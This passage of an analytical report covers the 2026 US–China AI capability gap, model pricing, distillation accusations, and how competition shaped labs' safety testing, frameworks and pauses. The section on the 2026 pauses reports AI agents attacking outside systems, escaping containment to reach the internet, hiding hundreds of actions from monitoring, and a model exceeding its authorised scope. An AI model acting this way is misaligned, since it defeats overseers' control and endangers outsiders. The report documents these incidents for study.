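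DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro scored close to Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing software (74% to 79%), and was slightly ahead in school mathematics contests. It was further behind on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language (44% to 60%), and on a set of unpublished abstract puzzles (46% to 63%).

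Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model clearly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, so private tests are better evidence of general ability. But outsiders can't check them, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. The Decoder, a German technology site, said CAISI probably had a political agenda, and noted that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap while CAISI's showed a widening one. However, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. Two months later it also found GLM-5.2 only six months behind, which an agency trying to exaggerate the gap would be unlikely to report.

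Some of the disagreement is only about when to start counting. CAISI counts eight months, from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 to the release of V4 Pro. Epoch AI starts counting when the frontier moves past the level the follower has reached. In Epoch AI's published scores, GPT-5 stayed within a point of the top until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. If V4 Pro is as good as GPT-5, it is about five months behind by Epoch AI's rule.

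Both rules measure the lag backwards, from the follower's present level to the date when the leader had it. scaling01 also estimates how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected users, in April 2026. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match it in March 2027, 11 months later, with a plausible range of 9 to 14 months. This projection assumes that both countries continue on their present trends, but it is more relevant to the first-mover claim than the backward measures are, because a follower in a real race has to match the winning system rather than an older one.

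The gap also depends on the kind of task. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a few simulated networks in which a model must complete a whole attack. One of these, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the long attack. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

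AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The drop to between 4 and 7 months is probably real, since AISI reused the same short tasks. Epoch AI later estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, but it used different tests, so its figure doesn't show that the gap had widened.

A model well behind the best ones can still be dangerous. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix becomes public before users receive it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

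### Kimi K3, from third place to ninth

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4, and was the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it on 16 July. It entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. In late 2022, some experts had put the lead at three years or more.

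By mid-September, K3 had fallen six places to ninth. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* explains that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released newer models. The drop overstates how far K3 had fallen behind, because one American company can take several places with versions of similar strength. But it shows that a trailing developer can look almost level with the leaders just after a release and well behind them two months later.

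K3 was probably never as close to the leading models as its third place on the index suggested. scaling01 points out that 58% of the index's weight goes to short programming jobs and to agent tasks, in which a model uses software to carry out a series of steps. Moonshot's list of 35 tests had a similar bias, with 24 measuring vision or agent work and none measuring hacking or advanced mathematics. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judged K3 to be at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six.

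Kimi K3's weakness was clearest in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into attacks. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 never did. In The Last Ones, a multi-step hacking test, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the public versions would have been less useful to an attacker.

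K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and only a handful of closed models had completed it before. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the small programs that make full use of a chip. This skill matters in the US–China race because faster kernels let a lab run more experiments on the same hardware, and Chinese labs are short of hardware.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree about how far Chinese models trail. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, while Anthropic's best model had scored 83.4. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall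 behind* warned that the lag could grow to nine months. At that time, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65.

A 3% gap is a poor measure of how many months Chinese models trail, because scores on a test with a maximum of 100 bunch together near the top. Only three of LiveBench's 15 best models were Chinese. Stanford University's yearly AI Index reported a similar gap of 2.7% in April, the same month CAISI tested V4 Pro and found it eight months behind.

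The 18-point gap in November is not directly comparable with the 9-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 on the same index in June. Artificial Analysis has since added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model invents facts. The nine-month lag is a projection based on the expected effects of new chip rules and defences against distillation, which nobody had yet measured. The evidence supports a lag of roughly four to eight months on broad tests for most of 2026, though it may have grown after September.

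### Price per token and cost per task

Chinese models are often much closer in price to American ones than their reputation for being many times cheaper suggests. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, did find Chinese models priced up to 17 times lower on OpenRouter, according to a translation of its report posted on the Chinese site Huxiu. The prices per token in this table come from CAISI and from The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, and the costs per task come from AISI.

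| What the user pays for | American model | Chinese model | American price ÷ Chinese price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tokens of output | Claude Sonnet 5, $10 | GLM-5.2, $4.40 | 2.3 |
| A million tokens of output | GPT-5.4 mini, $4.50 | V4 Pro, $3.48 | 1.3 |
| A million tokens of new input | GPT-5.4 mini, $0.75 | V4 Pro, $1.74 | 0.4 |
| A million tokens of repeated input | GPT-5.4 mini, $0.075 | V4 Pro, $0.0145 | 5.2 |
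| One solved hacking task | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One solved hacking task | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | V4 Pro, $0.28 | 45 |

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of finished work because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. A model with half the price per token saves nothing if it uses twice as many tokens. thezvi notes that Moonshot ran all of K3's tests at maximum effort, which typically takes far more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests.

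The 45-fold difference in the last row comes mainly from repeated input. A model on a long task rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one, and developers charge less for text their computers have already processed. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either version of Opus and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The same run would have cost $174 at DeepSeek's price for new input, so almost all of the text must have been repeated. A user who asks V4 Pro many short, unrelated questions would save far less.

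The choice of American model matters even more. AISI compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's expensive flagship, which has similar ability. CAISI looked for an American model close to V4 Pro in both ability and price, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This is still an advance for DeepSeek, because in September 2025 CAISI had found that its models trailed American ones on both cost and performance.

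Both agencies counted only tasks that both models solved, so their figures leave out the cost of failed attempts. If GLM-5.2 costs $6.12 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, each success costs $15.30 on average, slightly more than Opus 4.6 would cost for a task it always solves. Someone also has to identify the failed attempts. A cheap model is therefore best for large amounts of easy work, and loses its advantage as the work gets harder.

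Many customers split their work between Chinese and American models. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, says in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost. If a company sent those tasks to a Chinese model and the rest to an American model at $1 per task, then for every 100 tasks it would pay the Chinese developer $15 and the American developer $25. Its bill would be $40, compared with $100 if it used only the American model. The American developer would receive 63% of the $40 for doing a quarter of the tasks.

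Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in the month to August 2026 were Chinese, but customers spent more on American models. Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task, The Business Times reports. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China said that American companies had no good product for customers who want a cheap model that they control themselves.

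American companies responded with lower prices. At the end of July, OpenAI announced cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic later dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Meta and Nvidia released new open-weight models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, said that powerful open-weight models could make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their enormous investments. If so, cheaper competitors could slow the leader without overtaking it, because the leader relies partly on earnings from each model to pay for the next.

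The Chinese companies may not be able to keep this up either. Bloomberg Intelligence warned that the Chinese AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, with a price war in a market of more than 1,100 language models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to run short of money, and that their models would start to suffer three to nine months later. But investors were still generous in July. Z.ai's market value had risen from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

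### Explanations for the narrow gap

A lag of a few months is surprisingly small given how much more money American companies have. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports the index's figures for private investment in AI as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures exclude most state money, which matters more in China, and what large companies spend from their own profits. Osmonbekov links to a Fortune report that puts the big American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at about $700 billion. Alibaba's plan for reaching superintelligence includes more than $53 billion. One company's plan can't give a national ratio, but the American advantage is clearly very large. A 23-fold advantage in compute would imply a lag of about 14 months at the growth rates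 used earlier.

Efficient training is part of the explanation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model scored within two points of GPT-5. Its estimate for GPT-5, which is speculative, is about 11 times as high. Better algorithms normally cut the compute needed for a given capability by a little over a third in the five or six months between the two releases. After allowing for that, a roughly sevenfold difference remains. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, credits Chinese laboratories with a more efficient way for a model to pick out the relevant parts of a long text. He thinks they found it because they had too few chips to use the less efficient method.

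On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. According to Osmonbekov's account of their statement, the companies bought subscriptions to American models in bulk and trained on the answers. The agencies said the capabilities taken since 2024 were worth billions of dollars and that the practice had allowed DeepSeek to understate its training costs. At about the same time, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude.

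China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to its own science. According to the Korea Times, Beijing also described distillation as common in the industry and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Distillation is common, but the agencies complained specifically about unauthorised access to restricted models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a New York research and cultural organisation, said the allegations were still contested. She thought they mattered anyway, because the United States had spent years controlling chips and was only now discovering that a model's answers can also transfer technology.

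Some distillation almost certainly took place, but nobody outside the companies knows how much it helped. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is strong at programming but weak at hacking. American companies block many hacking requests in the public versions of their models, so a rival that trained its model on their answers would get few good examples of hacking. But K3 could show the same pattern if its developer had put little effort into training it to hack.

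scaling01 found that since the autumn of 2025 the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster on the Artificial Analysis index than the American ones, despite having less compute and weaker models to help with research. Distillation could explain this. So could the fact that a follower knows which goals are achievable, or luck, since scaling01 had picked out the two Chinese laboratories that were improving fastest.

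Developers also choose training problems that resemble well-known tests, which raises their models' scores more than their usefulness. The private tests suggest that this explains much of the apparent catching up. Interconnects reports that closed models have usually proved more reliable than open-weight ones with similar scores. But open-weight models have also become more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich.

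Chinese companies also rented good chips from data centres elsewhere in Asia, so they could use more than they owned. After the US government tightened the rules on these rentals in the autumn, Z.ai reportedly postponed its releases. If that report is right, rented chips had been helping Z.ai keep up.

The public rankings may also understate how far Chinese models trail. In July, scaling01 thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their strongest models, which the rankings leave out.

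Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies lost access to rented chips in the autumn, just as Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. American companies also hid more of their models' reasoning, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with this. If the gap did widen afterwards, the loss of chips and the limits on distillation are both plausible causes. But nobody can yet say how much each contributed, because Anthropic released a stronger model and Artificial Analysis changed its index within the same few months.

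### What China is competing for

Some observers think China is pursuing a different goal from the United States. DW, the German broadcaster, describes a Chinese strategy of releasing dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology, while American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the frontier. The Chinese government rarely mentions AGI in official statements and emphasises practical uses in industry. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain more from adopting a technology widely than from inventing it, this strategy makes sense even if China never has the best model.

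Chan, who testified at a congressional hearing on the AI competition in April 2026, told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that the race was proving more complex and messier than expected, and that Washington was starting to see the importance of adoption. In August, Reuters reported that the Trump administration planned to warn dozens of countries that they would lose their place in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, if they joined an AI organisation led by Beijing. The plan suggests that the administration cares about more than reaching superintelligence first.

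The leading Chinese laboratories have more ambitious goals than those in the official statements. Liang Wenfeng has said AGI is DeepSeek's true goal. Lin William Cong, a business professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told The Business Times that China's leading companies were building models as large as their hardware allowed. He cited K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and said, "This is not the behaviour of an ecosystem content with cheap application diffusion." K3's size is better evidence than Liang's statement, because a company that wanted only cheap, useful products would have little reason to pay for such a large model.

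Cong thinks Chinese laboratories want to reach the frontier while the government wants adoption, and that both descriptions of China are correct. Low prices don't show whether a company is aiming at superintelligence or at selling software to factories, because a company with too few chips has to be efficient in either case.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans often confuse China's ambitions with its achievements. Evaluations throughout the year showed Chinese models months behind, yet people kept describing China as catching up or even winning. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A six-month lead can seem comfortable to someone who expects ordinary competition but alarmingly small to someone who expects superintelligence next year, so better measurements may do little to settle the disagreement.

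### Beijing's debate about open weights

The Chinese government has started to doubt whether its companies should give their best models away. Reuters reported in 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to advanced models. The state media outlet Yuyuantantian, quoted in The Business Times, wrote that support for open models doesn't mean spreading every capability without conditions. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI could help hostile groups find and exploit software flaws. He was writing about Claude and GPT, but a Chinese model that anyone can download raises the same problem.

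A restriction could apply only to future models, because anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it. American programmers who rely on cheap Chinese models would have to pay for access to later ones or do without them. China would lose some of the foreign users it had attracted with low prices, and foreign rivals would have less to learn from.

If Z.ai and Moonshot stopped publishing weights, open models would immediately start to fall further behind closed ones, but China's lag behind the United States might not change. A government or company watching only open-weight models could wrongly conclude that China was falling further behind.

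The US government may restrict access to Chinese models before Beijing does. Some US agencies already ban DeepSeek's models on government devices. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would investigate whether Chinese open-weight models involved stolen intellectual property, and that it could respond with financial sanctions or trade restrictions on their developers. Sanctions could keep American businesses from using Chinese models, but developers in other countries could still download the published weights.

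## How competition has affected safety work and release dates, 2025 and 2026

Close rivals give an AI developer a reason to test less and release sooner. AI companies did release models faster in 2025 and 2026, and they weakened some of their safety promises. But they also stopped training several times, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to sell.

A company can neglect safety without having any rivals, so rivalry may not have caused all of the carelessness. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening and would do $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and it saves money by taking the risk. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance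 Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several reasons why AI developers may take too little care, including a race for market share, which requires a competitor, and judgment-proofness and overconfident founders, which don't.

### How quickly the lead changes

GPT-4 had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led between then and June 2026, including Claude 3 Opus, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times.

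That wording exaggerates the rivalry, because OpenAI often replaced its own model in first place. Three of the six longest leads (those of o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5) ended when OpenAI released a better model. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, far less than the margin of error, but Epoch AI counts any increase as a new leader. A company with no competitors would produce the same count if it released a slightly better model every 50 days.

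Release dates are better evidence of rivalry. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 all came out in the four weeks between 13 November and 11 December 2025. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI regained it 23 days later. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and their scores were within 0.3 points of each other. The companies were probably watching each other when they chose these dates, but moving an announcement by a few days doesn't necessarily shorten safety tests.

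Releases also became more frequent. Anthropic took 73 days to go from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, another 70 to reach Opus 4.7 and another 42 to reach Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 followed 12 days later. Better technology probably explains part of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for dangerous models, says that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often with less training. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Faster research brings faster releases even without competition, but it leaves less time to test each model unless testing gets faster too.

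### Shorter tests and missing reports

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed the shorter testing on pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. This is the most direct evidence that rivalry reduced safety testing, although most of it comes from anonymous sources.

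OpenAI updated its safety rules shortly after such reports, as The Decoder noted. The new rules partly address the complaint by calling for automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, and for occasional deeper investigations to check that those tests work. Automated tests can run thousands of questions through a model in a day, but they check only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. They might miss a danger like the one that took skilled testers two months to find in GPT-4.

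Some companies also released models before publishing a safety report. According to TechCrunch, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in March 2025, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.1 in April. Google called its release experimental and published a report about three weeks later. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it wasn't a frontier model. Epoch AI's scores support that description of the model, since GPT-4.1 scored about 4 points below o3-mini, which OpenAI had released in January. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in August. It could not have argued that Grok 4 wasn't a frontier model, because Grok 4 scored the same as OpenAI's o3.

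Rushing may explain these gaps, but writing up tests that a company has already done takes little time. A company may also omit the report because it expects no penalty.

### What the written rules say about rivals

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

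If another company releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", on four conditions.

1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to show this.

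The reasoning behind the clause is that if a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, a careful company protects nobody by withholding it and only loses customers. OpenAI says it added the fourth condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reports that the clause still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks.

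The second condition is weaker than it looks because small increases from several companies can add up. Suppose a rival's model makes 100 serious attacks a year possible and OpenAI's would add five, which OpenAI could reasonably call a small increase. If six companies each add five on the same reasoning, together they make another 30 attacks a year possible.

The fourth condition stops two companies with the same rule from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. It gives less protection if another developer takes no precautions, since both companies could then reduce their safeguards to almost nothing. The second condition might prevent this, but it depends on each company's judgment.

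Rivals can also influence OpenAI without this clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough to recommend release, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, which the company's board can reverse.

The framework's strictest rule applies to models at the Critical level, where OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the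 company's response a targeted slowdown, not a freeze. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and began releasing it two days later with its hacking abilities restricted, according to Axios and AFP.

OpenAI may have specified suitable safeguards by then, in which case it followed its own rule. But the rule is hard to enforce if the company is rewriting it just as a model reaches the limit. Competition may have made OpenAI reluctant to halt all work on Astra, though its published reasons don't show that.

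Competition played a part in Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

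The argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. The argument against it is that the condition for a pause may rarely be met, because the lead usually lasts only weeks. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more care only when its lead is large, and the policy makes Anthropic act the same way. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a programmer's blog, raises a similar objection to another Anthropic promise, to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

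### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused some of their work after AI agents attacked outside systems or escaped from the computers meant to contain them. The pauses came within months of an article on Anthropic's new policy in the newsletter Transformer, headlined "The end of voluntary pauses".

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Summer 2026 | The reinforcement learning pause lasted several weeks |
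| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | August 2026 | The pause lasted two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI restarted it |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | September 2026 | OpenAI resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | OpenAI shelved it |
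| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Planned for November 2026 | Anthropic moved it to January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August slowdown to one of these incidents and the early results on Astra. OpenAI spent the September pause attacking its own defences, using AI agents that tried to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

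These tests also helped people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's computers. In an earlier pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

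An 11-day pause uses up about 5% of a seven-month lead over China, but more than a fifth of the median seven weeks that a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. Some safety measures also take up compute for as long as they run. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20% more compute. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year as in the earlier examples, the monitoring would keep the company about three and a half weeks behind where it would otherwise be (ln 1.2 / ln 15 = 0.067 years).

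GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a release. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its safety requirements slow its releases.

These decisions show that competition doesn't always override safety concerns, but OpenAI may have made them out of self-interest. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and another attack on outsiders could bring lawsuits or new laws. Amanda Askell and her colleagues argued in 2019 that customers, courts and regulators could give companies such reasons to be careful. The OpenAI pauses fit that argument well, since they followed incidents that outsiders had noticed or were likely to notice.

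No incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted to protect the next model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety-related work and put new frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better.

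The blog Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and only Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Those shares rose about 7% when news of the delay came out, though index funds were buying them on the same day. The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because it disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

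An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. It delayed the release even though it had already dropped its promise to pause. Whether a company has promised in writing to pause is therefore a poor guide to whether it will.

Google did not follow Anthropic's example. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan American site, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei hopes to influence rivals through what he calls a race to the top, in which responsible companies attract better employees and others copy them. He tells new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the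 practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. He notes that Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place.

### Calls to slow down

Some leaders of AI companies have asked for a slowdown that would apply to their own companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to pace AI development. He later wrote that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

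Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He wanted AI progress to slow enough for safety work to keep up, and proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordination between companies, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

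On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might make it harder for companies to skip safety tests unnoticed. But these measures don't limit how fast companies develop AI, and on the same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

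Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes Amodei's September essay as a call for a slowdown. In a sequel two months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. He also asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait, so that people have time to study a new model before it helps build the next.

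Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, so outsiders can't easily check the 14-day rule. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the proposed law for a different reason. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

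OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's sequel. It wants to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to raise those limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Applying this requirement to every developer would keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI added that its September pause had set it back against competitors, and that it would rather forgo superintelligence than lose control of the future.

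OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is *e*ᴸ, where *L* is the loss from the scaling laws. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that predicting the next token is as uncertain as choosing among 7.4 equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens, and it may miss much of what a model gains from later training. Companies would therefore have to agree on one test and combine it with others, and OpenAI says that such scores don't guarantee that people can control a model.

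### Whether China would catch up

The usual objection to any American slowdown is that China wouldn't join it. Freedom Bunker makes this point sarcastically, saying that China will surely adopt Amodei's speed limit too. Amodei himself wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

By a rough calculation, a waiting period of two or three months for each generation of models could use up such a lead in about two years. Suppose American companies need six months to build each generation, and a two-month wait makes that eight. They would then progress at three-quarters of their former speed. If China kept its old speed, it would gain three months of progress every year and close a seven-month gap in 28 months. With a three-month wait, it would catch up in 21 months.

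This calculation probably exaggerates the effect. American companies could continue their research with older models during the wait, so they wouldn't lose the full two or three months. Chinese companies also learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too. But 21 months could be too short if the waiting period had no end date and solving the safety problems took longer. The objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by one country but weak against a delay of a few weeks.

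### Safety practice at Chinese laboratories

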